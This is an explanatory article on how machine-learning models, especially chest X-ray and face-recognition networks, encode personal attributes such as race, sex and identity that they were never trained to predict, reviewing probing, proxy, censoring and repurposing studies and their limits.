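# AI models that learn personal attributes nobody asked them to learn

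## What it means for a model to learn an attribute it was not asked for

Machine-learning models often learn information about people that their designers never set out to collect. A model trained to detect disease or rank job applications may contain information about a person's race, sex, age, income or identity, even when its data doesn't explicitly include them. Song and Shmatikov (2019) named this "overlearning" in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*. Medical imaging researchers more often say that models "encode" protected characteristics, which are attributes such as race and sex on which the law forbids discrimination.

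In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to detect disease in chest X-rays without giving it any patient's race. They then trained a small classifier on the network's internal numbers, and it could tell Black patients from others much better than chance. Radiologists do not know how to do this from the same images.

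### From an image to a prediction

The target is what engineers train a model to predict, in this case the presence of disease. Race is an unrequested attribute here, meaning a property of the person that the model can infer from its input but that is not the target.

The network receives an X-ray as a grid of brightness values. Successive layers of arithmetic turn the grid into a much shorter list of numbers, called the representation. In one of the networks that Glocker and colleagues used, this list has 1,024 entries. A final prediction layer multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of disease. Everything before that layer is the encoder. If x is the image, E the encoder and C the prediction layer, then the representation is z = E(x) and the prediction is C(z). The entries of z have no labels, and none of them stands for "enlarged heart"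 or "female", so nobody can tell what z contains just by looking at it.

Researchers use a probe instead. They freeze the encoder so it can't change, discard the prediction layer, and run the encoder on images from people whose attribute they know. They then train a small new classifier to predict the attribute from z, and test it on images from other people. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports using this method on disease models for chest X-rays, eye images and skin images, and finding substantial information about age, race and sex across these kinds of image.

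The usual score for a probe is the AUC, which is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the attribute than to a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. In the example above, the AUC for Black patients was 0.78, so the probe put about 78 of every 100 such pairs in the right order. This does not mean that it classified 78 percent of patients correctly.

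An AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, but a clinic needs a cut-off score to turn that ranking into decisions. The false positive rate at a given cut-off is the share of cases without the condition that the model wrongly flags. If it flags 200 of 1,000 healthy people, for example, the rate is 20 percent. The meaning of a false positive depends on the target. In X-ray models whose target is "no finding", it is a sick patient whom the model calls healthy. If the false positive rate differs between two groups of people, the difference is called an error gap.

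Developers often train an encoder once and reuse it for many tasks. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* examines one such encoder, trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. Users send in images and get representations back. They can build any predictor on these representations but cannot alter the encoder, so their predictors receive whatever patient information it captures. Even encoders developed outside medicine capture this kind of information. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, probed DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, on chest X-rays and predicted sex with an AUC of 0.98 and race with an AUC of 0.76.

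### Four questions to keep apart

A report that a model "knows" someone's race can mean several things. It helps to ask separately:

- Is the attribute present in the input?
- Does the model encode it?
- Does the model use it in its output?
- Does the use harm or help anyone?

Whether an attribute is present is a property of the data, and the most direct test is to train a model specifically to predict it, because success shows that the signal exists. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, did this with chest X-rays and recognized Black patients with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99. This result shows that the X-rays contain information about race, but not whether disease detectors learn it. To test whether a model learns race unasked, they froze a network trained on disease and probed it for race. The AUCs were 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the racial group.

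Data can contain a signal that no person can see. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a probe with three experienced radiologists on 480 chest X-rays, and the probe was better at identifying the patients' demographics. Stanford HAI's *Risks of AI Race Detection in the Medical System* (2021) warns that clinicians who cannot see an attribute would not notice a model making bad decisions because of it.

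A model encodes an attribute when a probe can predict the attribute from that model's representation, z. Encoding comes in degrees, and it is a weaker finding than it sounds because probes can recover some information even from a network with random weights.

A model uses an attribute if changing the information about it in z, the encoder's output, would change the model's output. Glocker and colleagues use colored shapes to explain how a model can encode an attribute without using it. To put numbers on this, suppose images show crosses or circles in blue or orange, and z has two entries, z₁ and z₂. The sum z₁ + z₂ is positive for blue and negative for orange, and the difference z₁ − z₂ is positive for crosses and negative for circles. A color classifier needs both entries because it adds them, but a probe can subtract them and identify the shape without error. Changing a cross to a circle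 while keeping the sum the same would not change the color prediction.

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) read patients' sex from frozen encoders with an average AUC of 0.942. They then subtracted from the representations whatever a linear formula could predict from sex, and retrained the classifiers that detect findings such as fluid or an enlarged heart. The classifiers' AUC fell by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to read from the same encoders, with an AUC of 0.774, but subtracting it lowered the classifiers' AUC by 0.018, the largest drop among the 24 attributes tested. The method captures only information that a weighted sum can use, so a more flexible classifier might still draw on sex. Within that limit, how well a probe reads an attribute is a poor guide to how much the predictions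 depend on it.

Whether a model's use of a personal attribute does harm depends on the case. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, point out that breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin, so a model that ignored sex or skin tone might diagnose less well. But a model that relies on these attributes can misdiagnose a man with breast cancer or a dark-skinned patient with melanoma. The reliance is a shortcut when the model uses a pattern that predicts the target in the training data but is not a sound basis for the prediction. For attributes that have a real link to disease, Brown and colleagues propose a working test that counts an attribute's effect as a shortcut if it does little for accuracy but changes how fairly the model treats different groups.

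They also showed that the amount of age information a model encodes does not by itself determine how much its performance varies with age. They trained models to detect fluid around the lungs, some on data in which they had strengthened the link between age and the condition and others on data in which they had evened it out. Then they compared models from which a probe could read age about equally well, to within roughly nine years. Performance differed by an average of 47 percent per decade of patient age in the models trained on the strengthened link and by 1.6 percent in the others.

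Harm can also arise even if the model never uses the attribute. Some applications compute the representation on a person's phone and send only that to a remote server, to keep the original data private. Song and Shmatikov showed that whoever receives the representation can train a probe on it. The attribute then leaks even if the prediction layer gives it no weight.

### Why training leaves the information in

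Training adjusts the encoder and the prediction layer to reduce the average error on the target. This error is calculated without the unrequested attribute, so two encoders that are equally useful for predicting the target get the same error, even if only one also carries the patient's age. Training therefore doesn't reward the encoder for dropping the extra information unless engineers add a penalty for keeping it. Ordinary training can still weaken that information as a side effect, but it often leaves some of it in place.

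Much of the information a model learns about unrequested attributes is also hard to separate from what the target requires. Kim and colleagues note that enlarged hearts and fluid in the chest become more common with age and show up directly on an X-ray, so a representation that captures those findings will tend to carry information about age as well. Song and Shmatikov found a more general overlap when they compared networks trained on a target with networks trained directly on a sensitive attribute. Early in training, the first few layers of both had learned very similar features. Song and Shmatikov's conjecture, which fits their data, is that some targets cannot be learned without general features that also help recognize people's attributes.

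Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images that each showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colors. They trained networks to name one of these properties, with the other two irrelevant to the answer, and probed for all three before and after training. Before training, probes could already read all three above chance from the upper layers, and could read color perfectly from one of those layers. Training made the target property easier to read and the irrelevant ones harder, but the irrelevant ones stayed above chance. "Learning" is therefore a slightly misleading word for some of what a probe finds, because part of the information passes through the network from the start and training only partly removes it.

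In a further experiment, when two properties both predicted the label perfectly, the networks favored the one that had been easier to extract before training. They favored color over shape, and shape over texture. In some cases, an easy but less reliable feature suppressed a harder, more reliable one. If a personal attribute is easy to extract and correlates with the target in the training data, a network may use it as a shortcut for the same reason.

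### How weak proxies add up

A proxy is an input feature that carries information about an attribute without naming it. Occupation is a proxy for gender wherever men and women tend to do different work. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare also list college, hometown and various résumé items as proxies. Most proxies are weak on their own, but according to the online text *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*, several slightly predictive features can together predict a sensitive one accurately.

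Take two equally common groups, A and B, and 20 cues about a person. Each cue points to the right group 60 percent of the time, and within each group the cues are independent of one another. A cue that points to A is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely to come from a member of A as from a member of B. By Bayes' rule it therefore multiplies the odds of A by 1.5, and a cue that points to B divides them by 1.5. Suppose 14 cues point to A and 6 to B. Then

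odds of A = 1.5¹⁴ / 1.5⁶ = 1.5⁸ ≈ 26 to 1,

which is a probability of 96 percent.

This person is easier to place than most. On average, 12 cues point to the right group and 8 to the wrong one, and a 12 to 8 split gives odds of about 5 to 1, or a probability of 84 percent. Across everyone, going with the majority of the cues and breaking ties at random gives the right group about 81 percent of the time. The AUC is 0.60 for one cue and 0.90 for all twenty. If someone deletes five cues, perhaps because they look the most suspicious, the remaining fifteen still give the right group about 79 percent of the time.

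Real cues overlap, which weakens the result. A postcode, a school and a bus route may all reflect where someone lives. If the 20 cues are ten facts, each recorded twice, then 14 against 6 amounts to seven facts against three. The odds fall to 1.5⁴, about 5 to 1, and the probability falls from 96 to 84 percent. If all 20 cues were copies of a single fact, the probability would be no higher than with one cue, 60 percent. But overlap also makes deleting a cue less effective, because a copy remains. Dependence between features can also help prediction, since two features may carry no information about the attribute separately but reveal it in combination.

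This undermines what Stanford's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* calls the "folk theory" of fair machine learning, that a model cannot discriminate by race if race is not among its inputs. The technical name is fairness through unawareness. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) reports that the field generally considers leaving the attribute out insufficient to prevent discrimination, because other variables also contain information about group membership. Removing the obvious proxies as well may achieve little. Facebook removed age, gender, zip code, school, religious views and several other items from the algorithm that finds new audiences for advertisers, but the resulting audiences did not change very much, according to lecture slides by Yan, Piech and colleagues (2021).

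In one such case, Song and Shmatikov trained a small network on the medical records of more than 55,000 patients to predict whether a standard index of mortality risk was above zero. They had removed age from the records, leaving 112 other features. A second classifier then used the network's representation to put patients into one of nine age ranges. It was wrong about two times in three, but its accuracy of 32.5 percent was about twice the 16 percent achieved by guessing.

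## Face classifiers trained on sex that also learned race and identity

The test on medical records was one of seven in Song and Shmatikov's study of overlearning, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020. Two others used photographs of faces. Song and Shmatikov say a model overlearns when it learns a sensitive attribute that is neither correlated with the target nor a finer or coarser version of it. A sex classifier that also learned to tell boys from men would not be overlearning by this definition.

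### The experiments on faces

Song and Shmatikov used two sets of face images. UTKFace has more than 23,000 images labeled with age, sex and race, and they downloaded 74,000 pictures of 500 people from FaceScrub. They shrank every picture to 50 by 50 pixels and trained a small network to predict sex, using 80 percent of each set. The network's last layer before the prediction turns a face into 64 numbers, and they attacked this representation.

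They then probed the network as someone who sees only the 64 numbers but can run the encoder on some labeled faces, half as many as in the training set. On UTKFace, the sex classifier was right about 90 percent of the time. The probe named the correct race 62 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for always naming the largest group. On FaceScrub, the probe picked the right person out of 500 in 34 percent of cases, compared with 1.4 percent for guessing.

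To check that race was not standing in for sex, they computed Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). For n people in a table with r rows and c columns,

V = √( χ² / (n · min(r − 1, c − 1)) ),

where χ² grows as the counts in the table depart from what two unrelated properties would produce. For sex and race in UTKFace they report 0.035, so the network had almost nothing to gain from treating race as a substitute for sex.

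The paper's figure for sex and identity in FaceScrub, 0.044, is harder to accept. Each of the 500 people has one sex, so identity determines sex and the formula gives 1. Identity is also a doubtful case under the paper's own definition, since it is a finer version of the target. The result still stands, because knowing only a person's sex could raise the success rate of guessing their identity from 1.4 percent to at most 2.8 percent, far below the reported 34 percent.

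Song and Shmatikov also trained sex classifiers on faces of a single race, then ran faces of four races through them. A probe identified race with 62.0 percent accuracy when the classifier had been trained only on White faces or only on Black faces, 60.9 percent when it had been trained only on Asian faces, and 60.8 percent when it had been trained only on Indian faces. The figure for the classifier trained on all four races was 62.2 percent. The single-race classifiers therefore captured almost as much information about race, even though their training could not have rewarded them for telling races apart.

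### Censoring, and undoing it

Song and Shmatikov then tried to keep the attribute out of the representation, using two existing methods. In adversarial training, a third network called the discriminator, D, tries throughout training to guess the sensitive attribute s from the representation z. The encoder E and the prediction layer C learn to predict the target y while making the discriminator fail:

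min over E and C, max over D, of the average of [ γ log p(s | z) − log p(y | z) ].

The first term is high when the discriminator gives the true attribute s a high probability. The discriminator is trained to raise this term and the encoder to lower it. The second term is the ordinary error on the target, and γ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second.

The other method penalizes information directly. It maximizes

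I(z, y) − β I(z, x) − λ I(z, s),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The formula rewards a representation for what it tells about the target and charges it for what it tells about the input x in general and about s in particular. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a large network, so the method optimizes an approximation.

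The table gives Song and Shmatikov's accuracies in percent. It covers the two face sets, tweets, Yelp reviews, photographs of places and photographs from Flickr albums. Song and Shmatikov did not apply the information penalty to text.

| Target → attribute | Target, uncensored | Target, adversarial | Target, penalty | Attribute, guessing | Attribute, uncensored | Attribute, adversarial | Attribute, penalty |
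|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex → race (UTKFace) | 90.4 | 90.2 | 88.2 | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Sex → identity (FaceScrub) | 98.8 | 97.9 | 97.7 | 1.4 | 33.7 | 30.2 | 10.6 |
| Indoors or outdoors → type of place | 91.4 | 90.8 | 89.8 | 1.4 | 31.0 | 12.6 | 2.3 |
| Age → author (tweets) | 76.2 | 58.0 | – | 6.9 | 38.5 | 34.3 | – |
| Review score → author (Yelp) | 57.8 | 56.8 | – | 15.9 | 33.1 | 27.3 | – |
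| Identity → two faces from one photo | 77.3 | 52.0 | 29.6 | 68.5 | 88.0 | 70.0 | 82.0 |

Song and Shmatikov conclude that censored models either fail at their task or keep leaking. The results on tweets and Flickr photographs support this, because performance on the target task fell sharply in both. The results on faces fit the conclusion less well. There, the information penalty cut the recognition of individuals by two thirds and lowered accuracy on sex by about one percentage point. In the test on types of place, the penalty reduced recognition almost to the level of guessing and lowered accuracy on the target task by 1.6 points.

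Stronger censoring did not help. On UTKFace, a higher γ made race easier to infer. Song and Shmatikov suggest that the simulated adversary may have dominated the training. A higher λ stopped the face models from learning the target at all.

They also recovered part of what censoring had hidden, using a method they call de-censoring. They trained a new network on labeled faces to predict the attribute, so that the attribute was easy to read from the network's internal numbers, z_aux. They then trained a one-layer network T to convert each censored representation z into something close to z_aux, by minimizing the squared distance ‖T(z) − z_aux‖², and read the attribute from T(z). After adversarial censoring, de-censoring raised accuracy on race from 53.3 to 59.4 percent, about two thirds of the way back to the uncensored figure. Accuracy on identity rose from 30.2 to 40.4 percent, more than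 the first attack had achieved without censoring. De-censoring recovered less after the information penalty, raising accuracy by 1.0 point for race and 5.8 for identity.

T uses only z as input, so it cannot add information about the person. The first attack must therefore have recovered less information than the censored representation contained, and the same is probably true for the uncensored one.

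### Repurposing a trained model

Someone who has the model itself can also retrain it to predict other attributes. Song and Shmatikov kept the early layers of a trained sex classifier, added new, untrained layers on top and trained the result to predict race or identity, using a labeled set 2 to 10 percent of the size of the original. The repurposed models scored 0.3 to 4.7 percentage points higher on race and 7 to 15 points higher on identity than networks trained from scratch on the same small set. In their results for medical records, however, repurposing did slightly worse than training from scratch at three of the five set sizes, although Song and Shmatikov write that it always helped.

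Repurposing also gets around censoring of the last layer, because a new classifier can be built on any layer. When only the last layer of the FaceScrub model was censored, a classifier built on its third layer still outperformed one trained from scratch by 5.6 to 7.4 points. Mild censoring of the first layer removed nearly all of that advantage and lowered accuracy on sex by 1.7 points. The strongest censoring of that layer tested lowered accuracy on sex by 45 points, to the level of chance.

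They conclude from this that regulators should concentrate on how people apply models, because learning itself cannot be a regulated purpose. They read the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as requiring companies to disclose every purpose for which they collect data and to obtain consent for it. But nobody can list what a trained model has learned, and a person with a few labeled examples can adapt it to a purpose its makers never considered, even after they have deleted the training data. Within their scope, the experiments support this argument, since a list of purposes does not limit what a model can do. However, someone still has to choose the new purpose and gather the labels, and a rule can apply to that person.

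### Does the network recognize race?

Song and Shmatikov say that a sex classifier "learns to recognize" race, but a probe can't establish that. The classifier only supplies 64 measurements of a face, and whoever trains the probe supplies the race labels. Similarly, a stranger could guess many customers' sex from a tailor's notebook of chest, waist and sleeve lengths, even though the tailor never wrote it down or had any use for it.

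The single-race experiment fits this reading well. A network trained only on Indian faces has no category for race, but it has learned to measure faces, and a probe trained on race labels can sort those measurements by race. The result supports the view that the features are general at least as well as it supports Song and Shmatikov's conclusion that overlearning reaches attributes missing from the training data.

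Comparing the probes with probes of an untrained network would help show how much training contributed, since Hermann and Lampinen found with colored shapes that a good deal is readable before training starts. Song and Shmatikov compare their probes only with guessing, so training on sex could account for much or little of the 62 percent for race. Their repurposing experiment gives a better estimate because it compares the repurposed model with a network trained from scratch, which starts from random weights. The repurposed model's advantage is therefore roughly what training on sex contributed, which was a few points at most for race and considerably more for identity.

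They also report that a sex classifier trained on pictures of 500 people moved further from its random starting point than one trained on the same number of pictures of 50 people. They conjecture that more varied data forces a network to learn more general features. The measurement shows that the features changed more, but not that the change involved race or identity.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) adopts a stricter standard from neuroscience, under which a pattern of activity represents something only if an observer can reliably decode that information from the pattern and the system also uses it. Song and Shmatikov tested only whether the information could be decoded. A strong signal also does not imply an important role. Lampinen and colleagues describe a network that learned to report two features perfectly, one simple and one complex. The simple feature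 accounted for over 50 percent of the variation in the last layer before the output and the complex one for about 5 percent, although the network used both in the same way.

None of this weakens the privacy result, which does not depend on use.

Song and Shmatikov suggest that overlearning is "intrinsic" to some tasks, and that there may be no set of features that reveals the sex of a face but not its race or identity. Taken literally, that is too strong for race, because the answer "male" or "female" is itself a representation and reveals next to nothing about race in UTKFace. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, object that the claim rests on too few cases, and they prove a more careful version of it. They measure the usefulness of a representation by how many times more often it gives the right target than guessing does, which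 for the UTKFace classifier is 90.4/52.3, or about 1.7. They measure leakage similarly, by how many times more often an attacker gets an attribute right with both the representation and the target label than with the label alone.

Their theorem assumes that every label remains possible for every input, which is reasonable for subjective labels such as "smiling." Under that assumption, every useful representation leaks some attribute by a ratio at least as large as its usefulness. The theorem does not identify the attribute, which could be one that nobody cares about. If the input determines the label with certainty, the proof does not apply, and an encoder that outputs only the label leaks nothing beyond it.

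Stadler and colleagues also trained models on 12 attributes in a set of 13,143 face photographs. A model trained to detect smiling, for example, helped an attacker tell whether the person was White. When they censored whichever attribute leaked most, another began to leak more, which they compare to whack-a-mole. They accept that hiding one chosen attribute sometimes works.

### Face models and general image encoders since 2025

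Modern face recognition networks are trained on identity rather than sex. *SensitiveNets* (2019) classified sex and ethnicity from a tenth of the features of a network trained to verify faces. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) used a network trained with ArcFace, a standard method for telling people apart. It obtained 96 percent accuracy for sex, where chance was 50 percent, and 90 percent for four ethnic groups, where chance was 25 percent. These figures are far higher than those of 2019 but less surprising, since a representation that singles out a person also determines that person's sex.

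Öztürk and colleagues argue from this that a representation cannot identify people perfectly and also be independent of their sex. Without removal, their system accepted 97.6 percent of genuine matches at a threshold that let through one false match in a thousand. When they removed enough information to bring predictions of sex close to chance, it accepted at most 82.4 percent. Their method also had the weakness that de-censoring had exposed. In one variant, the classifier used during training scored at most 51.8 percent on sex, but a new one trained afterward scored at least 62.2 percent.

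Repurposing has become easier. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, did it without the attribute-labeled faces that Song and Shmatikov needed. They ran the same photographs through a face-recognition network and through a general model that places images and text in a common space, such as CLIP, and fitted a linear formula that converts one representation into the other. This let them search stored face representations with phrases such as "an old person." Searches of the UTKFace dataset by sex, age and ethnicity scored 0.72 to 0.81, against about 0.28 for a random formula, on a scale where 1 means that every matching face ranks above every non-matching one.

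The best combination of models could also identify celebrities by name. Given the representation of a celebrity who was not used to fit the formula, it chose the right name out of 500 in 63 percent of cases, where chance was 0.2 percent. This works only for people who appear in the general model's training data. In a separate test, accuracy was 12 percent for people with a single picture in a collection of news photographs and 95 percent for those with more than 50. Rubab and colleagues stress that the formula adds no information about the person, so anything it reveals was already in the face representation.

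Results are more mixed for general image encoders, which nobody trained to recognize faces. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks*, Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the frozen representations of 41 models. For most models trained on images paired with text, the classifiers identified sex with about 99.9 percent accuracy, and the best result for ethnicity was 95.8 percent. Several classifiers built on Segment Anything, a model for outlining objects, scored exactly 76.00 percent on ethnicity. This suggests that they always named the largest group, which would make the 95.8 percent less impressive than it looks. Segment Anything also did poorly on sex. Learning to outline objects requires little detail about faces, but Sony and colleagues also averaged the model's output down to 256 numbers, which may have discarded some information.

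Identity matching varied even more between models. At a threshold that wrongly matches 1 percent of pairs showing different people, one version of CLIP correctly matched 97 percent of pairs showing the same person, while versions of DINOv2 matched 25 to 31 percent. Yet DINOv2's features predicted sex with up to 99 percent accuracy, so an encoder can capture one attribute much better than another.

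A stricter threshold changes the result for CLIP too. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (George, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) aimed for about one false acceptance in 10,000, a hundred times stricter, and tested linear probes on people they had not been trained on. The probes recovered little about identity from CLIP, DINOv2 and two other encoders, though they recovered the most from CLIP. The similarity between two pictures also depended more on the surroundings than on the face, so when a general encoder matches two photographs of one person, a shared background may be part of the reason. George, Yeh and colleagues work for Persona, which sells identity checks and has a commercial interest in encoders that do not count as biometric.

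## Race and insurance status read from medical images

It is more surprising for a network to tell a person's race from an X-ray than from a photograph. People often guess a stranger's race from a photograph, but radiologists do no better than chance with medical images, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*, and most had assumed the task was almost impossible.

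*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that networks trained directly to predict patients' self-reported race can identify it very well from medical images. The group had circulated an early version a year earlier as *Reading Race*.

The researchers used nine collections of images. Three were large sets of chest X-rays, together covering more than 200,000 patients: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford, and one from Emory University in Atlanta. The others contain chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of hands and necks. Apart from the mammograms, each covers fewer than 1,000 patients.

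The headline AUCs are 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms. The highest X-ray and CT figures and the mammogram figure came from new patients in the same collections that supplied the training images, although the abstract presents all the results as coming from outside collections. AUCs on outside collections were still very high, at 0.91 to 0.98 for chest X-rays and 0.87 and 0.90 for CT. On one outside CT collection, averaging the predictions for all the slices in a scan raised the AUC from 0.80 for single slices to 0.87, which illustrates how weak cues add up.

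### The explanations that fell short

Gichoya and colleagues then looked for something ordinary that could explain the result. They first checked how well suspected factors predict race without the image:

| Information given to the model | AUC for race | AUC from the images |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index (CheXpert) | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Breast density (mammograms) | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Breast density and age (mammograms) | 0.61 | 0.81 |
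| Disease labels (MIMIC-CXR) | up to 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together (Emory) | 0.65 | above 0.95 |

The image models also still predicted race well when one of these factors hardly varied. Among patients of similar body-mass index the AUC was 0.92 to 0.99, and among patients whose X-rays showed no disease it was 0.91 to 0.95, depending on the racial group. But when Gichoya and colleagues trained a model on MIMIC-CXR data in which every racial group had the same mix of diseases, its AUC was only 0.75. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, so the lower AUC may be due to a smaller training set, but the paper's main text does not discuss the drop.

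The researchers also altered the images. They clipped the brightest pixels because bone shows up bright on an X-ray and some studies report higher average bone density in Black patients. The AUC for Black patients stayed at 0.96 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.945 on CheXpert, although the researchers accept that some bone may have remained visible. When they filtered out fine detail, the models could still predict race until the images were very blurred. The models could also predict it from fine texture alone, in pictures that the radiologists on the team could not recognize as X-rays. The AUC was above 0.95 for images of 160 by 160 pixels or more, and it was still better than chance at 4 by 4.

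No single part of the body accounted for the signal either. When the researchers divided each chest X-ray into a grid of nine squares, removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases the models could predict race from a single square almost as well as from the whole image. Models trained on images from a single machine or a single hospital could still predict race.

The abstract concludes that the detection "is not due to proxies," but the paper's discussion allows that a combination of these and other features could be partly responsible. The evidence supports the more cautious claim, because a network that processes the whole image could combine many weak cues that a body-mass index or a disease label does not capture.

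An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues found a much weaker signal, with an AUC of 0.66 for race (uncertainty range 0.54 to 0.79) on 1,296 chest X-rays from one institution. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the method lowered the score. Jabbour's group first trained their network on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, then adjusted only its final layers on the institution's own images, and the labels may not have matched across the collections. Gichoya and colleagues could not check this because they had no access to the institution's images. A simpler explanation may be that adjusting only the final layers is close to using a probe. Glocker and colleagues' probe scored 0.78, which is within Jabbour's range.

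### The search for a cause

In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) reduced each of 298,827 chest X-rays to counts of how many pixels had each shade of gray, which removed all information about shape and position. A set of decision trees trained on these counts distinguished Black patients from others with an AUC of 0.77, and a neural network had an AUC of 0.69. Gichoya and colleagues had found that average pixel values predicted race no better than chance (AUC 0.50), so the information must lie in how the shades are distributed.

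This shows that part of the signal does not require anatomy, but it does not show where that part comes from. The shades in an X-ray depend on how much of the beam the patient's tissue absorbs, how strong the beam is, and how the machine processes the picture.

William Lotter examined the second possibility in a 2024 article in *Nature Communications*, which concludes that the settings used to take an X-ray influence how well AI recognizes race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) summarizes the article as finding that view position was a major contributor. Patients who can stand usually have the X-ray beam pass through them from back to front. For patients too ill to leave their beds, staff bring a portable machine and take the picture from the front. If one racial group gets more bedside X-rays than another, the view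 becomes a proxy for race.

Sutariya and Petersen followed Lotter in discarding side views and keeping one X-ray per patient. When they trained a disease model on the remaining MIMIC-CXR images and probed it for race, the AUC was only 0.64. They regard the choice of views as one of several precautions that reduce the risk of bias. But their result doesn't show how much the choice of views matters, because they kept both kinds of frontal view and also balanced their test set by race and disease. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered the probe's AUC on CheXpert from 0.62 to 0.59 but made no difference on MIMIC-CXR.

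A team led by Google researchers tried to make the cues visible. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, trained a classifier to pick out Black patients in the Boston X-rays, with an AUC of 0.961. They then trained an image generator to redraw X-rays in a way that preserved the classifier's output. By turning each of the generator's internal controls up and down, they found the changes that moved the classifier's score the most. A panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists studied the redrawn pictures and described three of these changes:

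- More conspicuous bones raised the score for Black race.
- A larger upper lung volume lowered it.
- Collarbones that sat higher relative to the top of the lungs also lowered it.

The panel thought that denser bones might explain the first change, but warned that diet, environment or another factor missing from the data could cause the difference in density. They considered the other two changes likely confounders. Large upper lungs are a sign of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some studies find this disease less often in Black patients, and doctors may also screen them for it less often. High collarbones are typical of bedside X-rays. The panel had expected more of these X-rays among Black patients, who are hospitalized more often, but in this collection the ratio of White to Black patients was higher among bedside X-rays than among standing ones. Lang and colleagues stress that their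 method finds associations and cannot establish causes. Bone density also can't fully explain how models detect race if, as Gichoya and colleagues found, they can still do so after the brightest pixels are clipped.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, described the differences in words. They trained a classifier to predict race on 15,000 chest X-rays, split equally among White, Asian and Black patients, and it reached about 75 percent accuracy. They then selected the X-rays it labeled White or Asian with more than 95 percent confidence. A language model proposed differences between small samples from the two groups, and a second model, which compares images with text, scored each proposal on all the images.

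The White group had more implanted ports for delivering drugs, more breathing tubes at a particular height in the windpipe, and more abnormalities such as large hernias. For the Asian group, seven of the top ten differences described normal findings, such as "well-expanded lungs." Shen and colleagues conclude that non-biological confounders largely drive the prediction of race.

Their evidence does not fully support that conclusion. RadDiff describes images using the vocabulary of radiology reports, which includes tubes and hernias but has no words for a slight shift in the distribution of grays. It would therefore tend to find tubes whether or not the classifier relied on them, and Shen and colleagues did not remove the tubes to see whether the predictions changed. On their own benchmark of known differences, RadDiff's first answer was right 47 percent of the time. The White list also included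 hernias and over-inflated lungs, which are differences in bodies.

### Different bodies or different pictures

The clearest evidence of where in an image a network detects race comes from heart scans. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2024) used magnetic resonance images of 218 Black and 218 White volunteers, matched by age and sex, from UK Biobank, a large British research project. A network distinguished the two groups with 95.9 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 55.4 percent, close to guessing, when the researchers cropped the images tightly around the heart, but was still 91.3 percent when they blurred the heart and left the rest.

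Heat maps of the areas that most influenced the network's output highlighted the heart in 6 percent of the images, parts of the body outside the heart (such as the fat under the skin) in 42 percent, and image artifacts in 50 percent. Artifacts can be hard to separate from the body because one common kind repeats the skin and fat as faint echoes across the picture.

Lee and colleagues also probed networks trained to outline the heart. A simple classifier predicted people's race from the networks' representations with about 95 percent accuracy, even when the networks had trained on people of only one race. Song and Shmatikov had found the same with images of faces.

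By chance, the White volunteers were scanned earlier, on average, than the other volunteers, and scanning practice may have changed slightly over those years. Lee and colleagues repeated part of the work with groups matched by scan year and concluded that the year did not matter. But they repeated only the part on how accurately networks outline the heart, so the scan year could still have helped the network that predicted race.

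There are two main explanations of how medical images come to contain information about race. One is that the racial groups in these collections differ on average in body composition, and the images show the differences. This would explain why a model trained in Boston also works at Stanford and Emory, why models can read race from hands and breasts as well as chests, and why the signal persists when all the images come from one machine. It doesn't explain which differences matter. Nobody has found a bodily trait, or a short list of them, that predicts race nearly as well as chest X-rays do.

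The other explanation is that hospitals take images differently for different groups. Exposure, view and processing affect the whole image, so this would explain why models can often predict race from one ninth of an X-ray, and why counting shades of gray works at all. It might also explain why radiologists miss the signal, since they learn to ignore such variation. But the results from other hospitals are harder to explain this way, because the link between race and imaging practice would have to be similar in Boston, California and Atlanta.

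Gichoya and colleagues discount imaging practice as an explanation partly because all patients in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert were X-rayed in the same locations and by the same processes, "presumably independently of race." Lang and colleagues' work counts against that presumption, since the racial mix of the Boston patients differed between bedside and standing X-rays.

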